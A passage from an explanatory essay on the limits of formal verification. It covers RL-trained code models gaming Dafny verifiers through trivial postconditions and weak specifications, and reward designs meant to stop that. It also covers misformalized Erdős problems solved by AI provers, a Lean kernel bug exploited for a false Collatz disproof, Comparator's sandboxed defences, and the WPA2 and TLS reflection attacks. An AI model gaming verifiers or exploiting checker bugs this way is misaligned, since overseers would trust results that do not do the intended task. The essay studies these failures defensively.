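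On 265 tasks that Tan kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Allowing for partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have verified at that peak. Tan examined the five held-out tasks for which the run had logged the model's answers. In one, an exercise about packing cowbells, the specification's only postcondition was that the result is at least 0, and the model returned 0. During training, the logged programs became much shorter and settled into repeated templates, as would be expected if the reward was selecting for evasion. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often the model met a specification without doing the task. The held-out score did not reveal the problem because the held-out tasks came from the same source as the training tasks, and their specifications had the same kinds of gaps.

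In another logged task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and the model called it. Tan also counts this as "specification hacking", but a user who wanted the remaining area of a farm would get the right number. The behaviour lies inside *W*, the set of behaviours people want, and the task failed only as training material. Counting such cases together with wrong programs would overstate how many wrong programs the verifier accepts.

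He tried to fix this by removing poor tasks. He had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks from a larger benchmark on their difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the exercise, and how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 tasks met the thresholds, including 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first run. When he repeated the training on the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Some of the drop from 0.581 presumably comes from closing loopholes, but the filter also removed easy tasks that the model could have solved without exploiting them.

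A later run used a larger model, gave it up to four attempts with the verifier's error messages, and deducted 0.5 for changing the specification or bypassing the verifier. By the end of training, the model verified 31.1% of the filtered held-out tasks, up from 5.4%. Tan changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which changes helped.

The 0.1 reward for compiling was itself a loophole. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives partial credit, but ties it to the specification. Before the model starts, the software counts the obligations the task requires, and the model earns credit for the weighted share it proves. Fixing the list in advance matters because a model can add a loop invariant that states only "true", which the verifier accepts at once. If the reward counted the model's own annotations, the model would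 get credit for that invariant.

A separate audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for assumptions that stand in for proofs. Its verdict outranks the verifier's:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A verified program with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program that verifies only with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
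| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A program that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The penalty for submitting nothing guards against inaction. A model that had learnt that most attempts score about zero might otherwise stop submitting.

Training with this reward raised the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that a 35-billion-parameter model verified from 66.1% to 93.5%. A control run that differed only in its reward, giving 1 for a soundly verified program and 0 for anything else, reached 71.0%. The graded reward can still rank candidates when every candidate in a group fails. In this experiment, partial credit seems to have helped a lot once the model could no longer earn it by creating easier obligations.

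The 93.5% is the share of programs that both the verifier and the audit accepted. The specification is the only statement of the task that the model receives, so a program that returns 0 would count as a full success on the cowbell exercise. The audit prevents the model from introducing gaps in the specification, but it doesn't check for existing ones.

Ma and colleagues also used an outside measure of success in SWE-Proof, a benchmark of issues from real Python projects. The model had to verify a small program that captured the required behaviour and repair the project itself, and hidden tests graded the repair. In the best run, which had help from a second model trained only to write proof annotations, 88.1% of the small programs verified and 72.5% of the repairs passed. Without the second model, verification rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the trend in successful repairs was indistinguishable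 from zero. These results suggest that a team should measure the software it will actually run, even when the proofs are improving. They don't measure the gap in the specifications, because the verifier and the tests examined different code.

### Rewarding specifications

*Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write specifications for existing Dafny programs and at first rewarded it when the verifier found specification and code consistent. The model exploited this reward in an even simpler way, by writing weak specifications that were trivially true of the code. This is a Goodhart effect because the weak specifications appeared while the model was learning from that reward.

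*SpecRL* (2026) explains why training can get stuck on trivial specifications. Suppose a model has learnt to write "ensures true", a postcondition that every program meets. A more informative specification usually fails at first, because some detail is wrong or an annotation is missing, so it scores lower than "ensures true". The model would have to make many lower-scoring attempts before it found a specification that was both informative and provable.

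SpecRL therefore gives zero reward for empty specifications such as "ensures true", for "requires false" (a precondition that no input meets), for assume statements, and for changes to the code. A list of forbidden phrases can't be complete, since "ensures result = result" is just as empty as "ensures true". SpecRL also uses tests to reward specifications for how much behaviour they capture, and this reward is harder to earn with an empty formula.

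### How often language models leave an opening

*Verus-SpecGym*, from May 2026, measures how well language models turn a description in words into a formal specification. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each problem, the model writes one condition for valid inputs and another for correct outputs. The benchmark turns these conditions into runnable code and tests them on concrete cases. A specification succeeds only if it accepts every valid input and correct answer among these cases and rejects every invalid input and wrong answer.

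Many of the cases that a specification should reject come from "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break one another's programs. Hacks are likely to expose subtle errors because each targeted a program that had already passed the official tests. Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

| Model | Passes all tests | Accepts everything it should | Share of the latter that also accept something wrong |
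|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% | 24% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% | 13% |

The last column follows from the other two. It matters most to someone relying on a proof, because a faulty program could satisfy these specifications. Newer models may do better.

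Misunderstanding the problem explains only part of this. The researchers could also test GPT-5.3-Codex's ordinary Python code for 187 of the problems where it wrote a wrong specification, and the code solved 153 of them. The model was also unreliable. In three runs over all the problems, it wrote a correct specification at least once for 75.6% of them but all three times for only 34.8%.

One of its failures concerned a problem that asks for the whole numbers from l to r to be split into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers in each pair are not both even. For the numbers 3 to 6, this specification accepted the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 5), although 3 divides both 3 and 6.

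Whether a search would exploit this hole depends on which programs it tries. The problem guarantees an even count of numbers, so a program can pair neighbours, as in (3, 4) and (5, 6). That is always correct, because consecutive numbers share no divisor above 1. Another program, about as simple, pairs the smallest number with the largest and works inwards. It always pairs an odd number with an even one, so it always satisfies the weak specification, but for 3 to 6 it gives the wrong answer above. A generator that looks for a short program could find either.

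In another problem, the program receives a list of sticks and must choose four that form a rectangle, making P²/S as small as possible, where P is the perimeter and S the area. For sticks of length 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5, the possible rectangles are:

| Sides | P²/S |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 18 |
| 2 and 8 | 25 |
| 1 and 8 | 40.5 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's specification requires that the four sticks form a rectangle but not that the value be minimal, so it accepts all three rectangles. A program that stops at the first rectangle it finds is simpler, faster and easier to prove against the specification than one that compares them. A search for simple, fast programs would probably produce the first kind here.

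The study didn't train models on these scores or generate programs to fit the faulty specifications, so it shows flaws that optimization could exploit, but not Goodhart effects. The models could test their draft specifications on three sample cases. A correct specification accepts all three, so one that accepted everything would also have passed. But the specifications in these two examples each include several correct conditions and omit one, which looks more like a mistake than an attempt to satisfy the samples.

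Using a second language model as a judge is only a partial remedy. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. Tan's filter also relied on a language model's judgement, so some weak tasks probably passed it.

People also miss such errors. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it. Automated testing found the fault, and the corrected specification requires an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists.

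The terms "sound" and "complete" can also mislead in this field. Lahiri calls a specification "complete" if it rejects wrong behaviour and "sound" if it accepts correct behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* swaps the two meanings.

### Specifications that copy a bug

Verification is meant to find out whether code is correct, so a model may have to write a specification for code that contains a bug. If the specification describes what the code does instead of what it should do, the incorrect program passes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) studied this with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. Three language models received the requirement and the code, without being told whether the code was correct, and wrote a specification. The verifier Frama-C then checked the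 code against the specification.

The table shows how many programs passed. The last column is the probability that a passing program is wrong, calculated from the study's counts on the assumption that half of all submitted programs are wrong.

| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Wrong programs whose specification copied the bug | Probability that a passing program is wrong |
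|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 48 | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 69 | 36 | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 | 13% |

A pass is therefore some evidence that the code is correct, but far less than the word "verified" suggests. In the remaining cases where a wrong program passed, the specification was too weak to expose the bug. The team separated the two kinds of case by running each specification on up to 40 tests. The resulting labels agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the split is approximate. The number of wrong programs that passed doesn't depend on this split because it comes directly from the verifier.

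A failed check is also hard to interpret. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that was valid and, as far as the tests could show, faithful to the requirement. Many of the others failed verification because the specification was wrong in some other way. The models also ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have lowered their scores.

Copying a specification from the code can make it easier to prove. In one example, the code correctly returns 2n(n − 1) + 1 as the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows by 4(n − 1) cells at step n. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote the postcondition "the result is 2n(n − 1) + 1", and Frama-C proved it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the count step by step, as the requirement does. That specification captures more of the task, but proving it takes an induction that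 Frama-C couldn't complete by itself. If the programmer had mistakenly written 2n(n + 1) + 1, a specification copied from the code would have contained the same mistake and passed just as easily.

On the correct programs, specifications written from the code alone verified 22.7% of the time, averaged over the three models. Adding the requirement lowered this to 18.5%, and replacing the code with just the function's signature lowered it to 9.3%. A team that chose its method by verification rate would therefore give the model the code without the requirement, and the resulting specifications could do little to reveal that a program didn't meet the requirement.

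In the main experiment, the models wrote each specification once and received no reward for passing, so the bugs they copied were errors, not products of a search. A later experiment did include a form of search, in which a model revised its specification up to three times using the verifier's messages. On wrong programs, revision increased the number of faithful specifications from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For GPT-5.5, the number rose in the first round but ended at 251, down from 256. These results show little sign of a Goodhart effect so far.

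Wang and colleagues designed the procedure to avoid specifications that miss bugs in the code. A language-model judge could end the revisions while verification was still failing if it rated the specification faithful to the requirement. Earlier methods stop only when verification succeeds. If the code is wrong on some valid input, it can never be verified against a specification that fully captures the requirement, so these methods either run out of attempts or end with a specification that misses the bug.

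## AI provers, unintended theorem statements and faulty proof checkers

Machine-checked mathematics is a cleaner case than generated code, where researchers often have to infer what a specification should have required from tests that only sample those requirements. In mathematics, someone fixes the statement before the search for a proof starts, automated provers have become strong, and experts can usually say what the statement was meant to express. This makes it easier to separate two failures: a valid proof of a statement that nobody intended, and an invalid proof that the checker accepts.

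Much of the evidence comes from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean.

### An easier version of Erdős problem 124

In late 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version of problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic. Within hours it returned a complete proof of a problem that had been open for decades.

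The question starts with a few whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. List all their powers, including the 1 that each base contributes:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

The question is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of entries from this list, using each entry at most once. The only condition on the bases is that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add to at least 1. Here the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add to exactly 1.

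The answer is yes, and a proof takes only a few lines. For any entry x, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the smaller entries therefore add up to at least x − 1, so no entry exceeds the total of the smaller entries by more than 1. By Brown's criterion, this means the sums reach every whole number.

In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question, which was whether the sums still reach all but finitely many whole numbers after deleting the 1s, or any number of the smallest powers of each base. Without the 1s, the same calculation guarantees only that the smaller entries add up to x − 4, which is not enough for Brown's criterion. The bases must also have no common factor, because if they were all even, no odd number could be a sum. In two later papers, Erdős posed the version that keeps the 1s, and Aristotle solved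 that one. Alexeev said that it had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version. Bloom decided to keep the harder version open.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the library that contained the Lean statement, reports that the statement included an extra hypothesis by mistake. This made the statement weaker than intended, but Aristotle's proof didn't use that hypothesis.

Nobody cheated, and it is debatable whether the result was unintended, since Erdős did ask the easier question. However, the AI system did not solve the problem that four mathematicians found hard in 1996.

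### Nine statements, seven problems, four clear answers

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) describes a larger trial, using Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Nexus. A language model drafts a proof in Lean, and the compiler checks it and reports which steps fail. The system keeps and varies the promising drafts, and passes smaller gaps to a specialised prover. It therefore uses the compiler's feedback to guide every round of the search.

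The system attempted all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in the library and resolved nine. Two of the questions dated from 1970, according to Aarhus University, where one of the paper's authors works. The library divides some problems into parts and includes variants, so several statements can belong to one problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI and the University of Manchester, traced the nine statements to seven problems and counted four of those as unambiguously resolved.

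| Problem | What the system settled |
|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | The problem itself |
| 26 | The problem itself, by disproving a weaker claim |
| 741 | Two readings of one part, with opposite answers |
| 12 | Two of three parts |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed, but not the main question |

The answer to problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density". Let A be a set of whole numbers, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. The first part is to decide whether every A for which A + A has positive density can be split into two sets B and C so that B + B and C + C both have positive density.

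The density of a set describes what share of the numbers from 1 to N belong to it when N is large. For the even numbers, this share settles at one half. For numbers whose first digit is 1, it is about 56% at N = 1,999, falls to 11% at N = 9,999 and then rises again. The share never settles, so this set has no exact density. Its *upper* density is 5/9, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, and its *lower* density is 1/9, the lowest such level.

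The system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The claim for lower density remains open. The two results are compatible because if A + A has positive exact density, it also has positive upper density, so some split gives both B + B and C + C positive upper density. In a counterexample to the exact version, the share for at least one of them must then fluctuate forever, so it has no exact density even though the sums haven't become rare. Someone who wanted to know whether the sums remain plentiful would probably learn more from the proof than from the disproof. The checker could not detect any of this because it received one precise definition at a time.

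### The error record of the Formal Conjectures library

The statements in these trials came from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. It holds 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research questions. Contributors have fixed 291 *misformalizations*, the maintainers' term for statements that don't capture the intended mathematics.

| Source of the error | Number fixed |
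|---|---|
| The translation dropped a condition or otherwise changed the claim | 140 |
| The translator overlooked how Lean represents numbers or operations | 103 |
| The original text relied on an unstated convention | 23 |
| The claim had changed as people repeated it in the literature | 15 |
| The translator misjudged how Lean reads an expression, such as its brackets | 9 |
| The original text contained a mathematical error | 1 |

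Lean's natural numbers cause some of the errors in the second row. They start at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Another error in that row came from a definition of polynomials with odd coefficients, which required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient of 0 for every power above its highest, and 0 is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem beginning "if all the coefficients are odd" would have held vacuously.

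One of the unstated conventions came from a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem is whether, given two sets of numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, some member of one set and some member of the other must add up to a composite number. Green meant this for large N, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. That version is false because at N = 1 both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is then 2, which is prime.

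This statement was too strong. In a program specification, that kind of error mostly wastes time. For an open question in mathematics, however, a prover is usually allowed to give either a proof or a disproof. An error in either direction can therefore let it succeed without settling the intended question, because a statement that is too strong can be easy to disprove and one that is too weak can be easy to prove.

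Problems that require a value as the answer have a further loophole. A solver asked for the smallest n with some property could define its answer as "the smallest n with that property" and prove it correct. *Formal Conjectures* points out that Lean can't check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful, so the library keeps the answer separate from the proof for people to inspect.

Few of the errors in the library seem to make a statement easier. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that were unfaithful, a count the auditors treat as a minimum. Seven were at least as hard as the intended claim, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker. Half of the sample was solved research questions and the rest was simpler material. It contained no open problems, so the error rate among open problems may be higher.

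### Why provers find the faulty statements

The maintainers regularly run provers such as AlphaProof on the whole library and inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand. Most of these reveal misformalizations. Selection can explain why this share is so much higher than the three weakened statements in 100.

Suppose a library has 1,000 open statements, and 30 of them are misstated in a way that makes them much easier than intended. A prover proves half of those 30 and 1% of the other 970. That gives 15 proofs of unintended statements and about 10 of intended ones, so more than half of the proofs don't address the intended question, even though 97% of the library is stated correctly.

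In this example, a stronger prover has a smaller share of irrelevant successes. If it settles all 30 faulty statements and 10% of the others, only 24% of its successes are irrelevant. In the example of the 10,000 programs, by contrast, a larger search was more likely to deliver an unwanted program, because all the candidates competed for one place. A success on one statement doesn't displace a success on another, and the prover eventually runs out of easy faulty statements to settle.

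The maintainers take advantage of this effect by using the provers to check the formal statements, since a quick disproof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to reread its statement. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus also found it effective at catching flawed formalizations. However, the method only finds errors that make a statement tractable. A misformalization as hard as the original question can stay in the library for years, and a prover may eventually settle it with a long and impressive proof.

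### Seven hundred problems in ordinary language

A study without Lean gives an idea of how much a proof checker contributes. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. In December 2025, they gave it 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. A verifier, also a language model, kept 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them.

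| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 79% did not solve the intended problem. Five of the remaining 13 seemed to be new, and the other eight were for problems that already had solutions in the literature.

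Solutions most often missed the point because a technical term had several valid meanings. Aletheia had not been given the conventions set out on Bloom's website and often chose a different meaning. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had omitted something. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution. Outside experts then pointed out that the paper's wording was flawed.

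If someone had translated the problems into Lean, a sound proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed answers, but not the 50. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification can't help with problems of this kind, which is slightly too strong. A Lean statement fixes every definition before the search begins, so the prover can't pick a convenient meaning. Whoever writes the statement chooses the meaning instead, and they can look up the conventions, though they may still get them wrong.

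The two DeepMind studies can't be used to determine whether formal provers have a better success rate, because they used different systems and counted different things. They agree that people are still needed after a proof passes a correctness check. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest using formal verification to select which proofs people should review. Feng and colleagues found that, once the mathematics had passed, the longest and hardest step was establishing what the question meant and whether somebody had already answered it.

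### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

As far as anyone knows, all the proofs described so far were valid for the statements they proved, but in July 2026 a checker accepted an invalid proof.

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or disproved it. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained none of the placeholders that mark an unfinished proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

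The proof exploited a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes a postmortem in which Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the kernel failed to check one component of a certain kind of definition. The logic Lean is based on was not at fault. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour.

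Everything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of one can be made to accept a proof of any statement. The disproof therefore contained no information about the Collatz conjecture, since the same trick could also have "proved" it. This suggests a way to tell the two failures apart. If someone can adapt a suspicious proof to show that 1 = 2, the checker is at fault. The proof of problem 124 can't be adapted in this way because it is a valid proof of its formal statement.

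An ordinary user was very unlikely to run into the bug, because Lean's normal front end caught the error and only a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel could avoid that check. Wayne's judgement that prover bugs are rarely to blame still seems correct for people who want their proofs to be right, but it is a poor guide to a search that is rewarded for whatever the kernel accepts.

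### What a second checker adds

The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel omitted, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had since fixed. The part of the proof that the official kernel never inspected contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

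Two independent checkers protect extremely well against honest mistakes. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a faulty proof, both would accept it about once in a trillion attempts. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who knows the bugs, because they can write a proof that exploits a bug in each checker. The attack depends on both checkers having an exploitable bug at the same time. If each had one 10% of the time, independently of the other, both would have one 1% of the time. The second checker would then reduce the risk by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a million for honest mistakes.

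The second checker's implementation must also be independent of the official kernel's. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had ported the relevant part from the kernel. The second checker must also be up to date. Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 advises anyone who may receive malicious proofs to upgrade both nanoda and Lean.

Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the two bugs became known within days of each other, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models able to find such bugs had only just become available. Other discoveries from the same summer fit this explanation. A week before, Lean had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. People working with AI tools also found seven kernel bugs in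 Rocq, another proof assistant.

People examined Lean more closely after the Collatz case and found more soundness bugs. The release notes of 10 August list five definite ones, including the two already mentioned, and one possible one. The developers also added several checks as a precaution. These findings are a reason to trust earlier versions of Lean less and later versions more, provided that the people who search for bugs report them. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

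Parts of a proof checker outside the kernel can also fail. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean could display blue ticks beside a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The cause was a fault in a function that cuts up text, which the company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The company stresses that this was not a kernel soundness bug, but it would still have misled a user who trusted the ticks.

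### The defences in FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, a test of AI systems that Epoch AI published in September 2026, is meant to prevent both failures. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website, and a system must prove or disprove each one in Lean. With a limit of $300 per attempt, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, and four other models resolved none. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more.

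A submission counts only if a program called Comparator accepts it. The organisation that develops Lean maintains Comparator and designed it to withstand provers that try to cheat. The table lists its checks and the precautions around it.

| Defence | What it prevents | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted theorem, and every definition it uses, must be identical to a trusted copy | Proving a similar-looking theorem, or changing what a word means | True proof of the wrong statement |
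| An expert reviews the trusted copy | A trusted copy that asks the wrong question | True proof of the wrong statement |
| The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms | Assuming the result, or leaving a gap | False proof |
| Comparator replays the whole proof through a fresh copy of the kernel | Switching off or bypassing the kernel while the proof compiles | False proof |
| The prover and the checker run in separate containers, without network access | Altering the checker, its library or its verdict | False proof |

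The requirement about definitions matters because a theorem's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. If a submission could redefine "prime" as "greater than 1", the conjecture would be trivial to prove.

Using an identical statement also means that nobody can adjust the statement after seeing the proof. A team that writes its own formal statement after finding a proof may unknowingly choose the version that the proof happens to fit. In the summer of 2026, an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, was formally confirmed against a statement already in the Formal Conjectures library.

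Comparator cannot check whether the trusted copy states the intended problem, so people have to. Fifty of the 68 statements came from Formal Conjectures. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. An automated system translated the other 18, and he reviewed each of them. Where Erdős's question was unclear, he usually chose the hardest interpretation. The test also avoids questions that ask for a value. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the test includes one conjecture for each number.

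This care is necessary because successes are so rare. Astra resolved two of the 68 statements under the standard budget. If 3% of the statements had been much easier than intended, as in the library's audit, that would also have been about two. Without the review, a reader couldn't have told from the score whether the results were mathematical achievements or translation errors.

The defences against false proofs have a limit too. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test still relies on the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. Replaying a proof through a fresh kernel doesn't help if that kernel has a bug, and Lean's developers confirmed that the bug behind the Collatz disproof worked even against Comparator. Of the five definite bugs in the August release notes, two could get past Comparator. The notes recommend also running an external checker such as nanoda, a defence that Adamczewski and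 Bloom don't describe.

Bloom's reading of the proofs may be the best protection against a kernel exploit for the five conjectures that Astra resolved. Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns how tightly one can pack whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Astra found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, and Bloom reworked its argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 74 in six attempts, using what appear to be three distinct arguments. An exploit like the one in the Collatz case contains no argument about the problem that a mathematician could rework.

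Reading a proof also helps show whether the statement was the intended one, since a solution that depends on N = 1 or an empty set is easy to recognise. But Adamczewski and Bloom describe the current explanations as placeholders until experts write full papers. Bloom also both chose the statements and interpreted the proofs, and other mathematicians may disagree with him about what Erdős meant.

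## Attackers against verified protocols and programs

A security proof for a protocol needs a model of what an attacker can do. The usual model is the Dolev–Yao attacker, who controls the whole network and can read, block, alter and replay every message but can't decrypt anything without the key. Even so, people have broken protocols proved secure against this attacker by doing things that the model left out or that the proved property did not forbid.

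### WPA2 and the key installed twice

WPA2 is a widely used protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. A client, such as a laptop, and an access point start with a shared secret, often derived from the Wi-Fi password, and exchange four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The client sends a random number of its own. Both sides can now compute the same session key from the secret and the two numbers.
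3. The access point confirms that it has the key. The client installs the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it.
4. The client confirms, and the access point installs the key too.

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, proved this handshake correct in a logic designed for reasoning about protocols. They showed that each side really is talking to the other and that the session key stays secret. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, give an example of how to write such a secrecy property, here in lighter notation:

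Installed(user, key) at time t₁ ⇒ there is no time t₂ at which the attacker knows key

This formula doesn't restrict how often the client installs the key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker can exploit this. The client encrypts each packet using the key and a packet number, which goes up by one per packet and resets whenever the client installs the key. If message 4 gets lost, the access point sends message 3 again. The client then reinstalls the same key and resets the packet number, so it encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking message 4.

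The key and the packet number together determine a stream of bits, which the client combines with the message by XOR (written ⊕), an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If messages m₁ and m₂ both use the stream s, an eavesdropper who has recorded both can compute

(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The stream cancels out, so anyone who can guess m₁ can work out m₂, and much network traffic is easy to guess. The attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate either side in the handshake, so both of the properties proved in 2005 still hold.

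As Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) point out in *Release the Kraken*, the encryption also had a security proof. The flaw lay in how the handshake and the encryption interacted. Encryption of this kind is secure only if no packet number repeats under the same key. That is a precondition, like the insertion step's requirement that its list already be sorted, and neither proof showed that the handshake maintained it.

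A stronger property alone would not have exposed the attack, because the 2005 model contained three simplifications that, according to Cremers and colleagues, would each have hidden it. The model ignored the properties of the encryption. It tracked only the group key's counter and treated it as always increasing, although devices that follow the standard can reset it. It also ran each protocol as a fixed sequence, without the repeated messages that cause the resets.

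The standards body IEEE amended the standard, but this first official repair also failed. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed it by attacking the group key, which protects messages that the access point broadcasts to all its clients. They let the client install a new group key, then used messages from a power-saving mode to make it reinstall an older one.

Cremers and colleagues then built a model that includes repeated messages and the power-saving mode. The attacker in this model learns a key as soon as a packet number repeats. This exaggerates the harm, so a proof in the model also covers the real encryption. The team proved secrecy and authentication for clients with two repairs that Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed: the client never resets the packet number of an installed key, and it deletes the group key before going to sleep. Without these repairs, the known attacks work in the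 model.

Even this proof has acknowledged limits. It leaves open whether an attacker can make a client reinstall a group key, which could let the attacker replay old broadcast messages. It also doesn't cover Kr00k, a separate flaw in which some Wi-Fi chips kept transmitting after a client had been disconnected, because those chips did not behave as the design expects.

### TLS 1.3 and a server that talks to itself

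Browsers use TLS to secure their connections to websites. According to *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*, version 1.3 was developed alongside several formal analyses and proofs, so it had far more scrutiny than WPA2. A server normally proves its identity with a certificate, but two machines can skip this step if they already share a secret, called a pre-shared key. *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019) describes the reasoning that, because only the client and the server know the key, each can identify the other by it.

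Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie* (2019), showed a flaw in this reasoning. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends a machine's own messages back to it. For example, two storage servers, A and B, might keep copies of each other's files. They share one key, and each acts as the client when it sends a file and as the server when it receives one. When A opens a connection to B, an attacker redirects the connection back to A. A's server side knows the key, so its client side accepts it as B. A then stores its backup on its own disk and will lose both copies if the disk fails. The attacker never has the key and can't read any of the files.

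Drucker and Gueron write that authentication by pre-shared key relies on the assumption that the key "is not shared with others". This is true in the example, because only A and B have the key. But the argument requires a stronger assumption, that one holder of the key always acts as the client and the other always as the server. This is obvious for a browser and a website, which may be why it remained implicit.

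A list of what a model omits would probably not have helped, because it can record what somebody decided to leave out but not an assumption that nobody noticed making. *TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin* documents a formal model that includes key exchange with a pre-shared key alone, and it lists parts of TLS that the model omits, such as alert messages.

The repair is easy once the assumption is explicit. A and B can use a separate key for each direction, or they can derive the key from the shared secret and both parties' roles. A later extension to TLS supports the second option. A's sending side would then use a key for "client A, server B" and its receiving side would use one for "client B, server A", so a connection from A to itself would fail.

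### The unverified parts of lean-zip

A verified program can depend on unverified code in the same way that the WPA2 handshake depended on the encryption. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library for compressing and decompressing files, together with machine-checked proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems says that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

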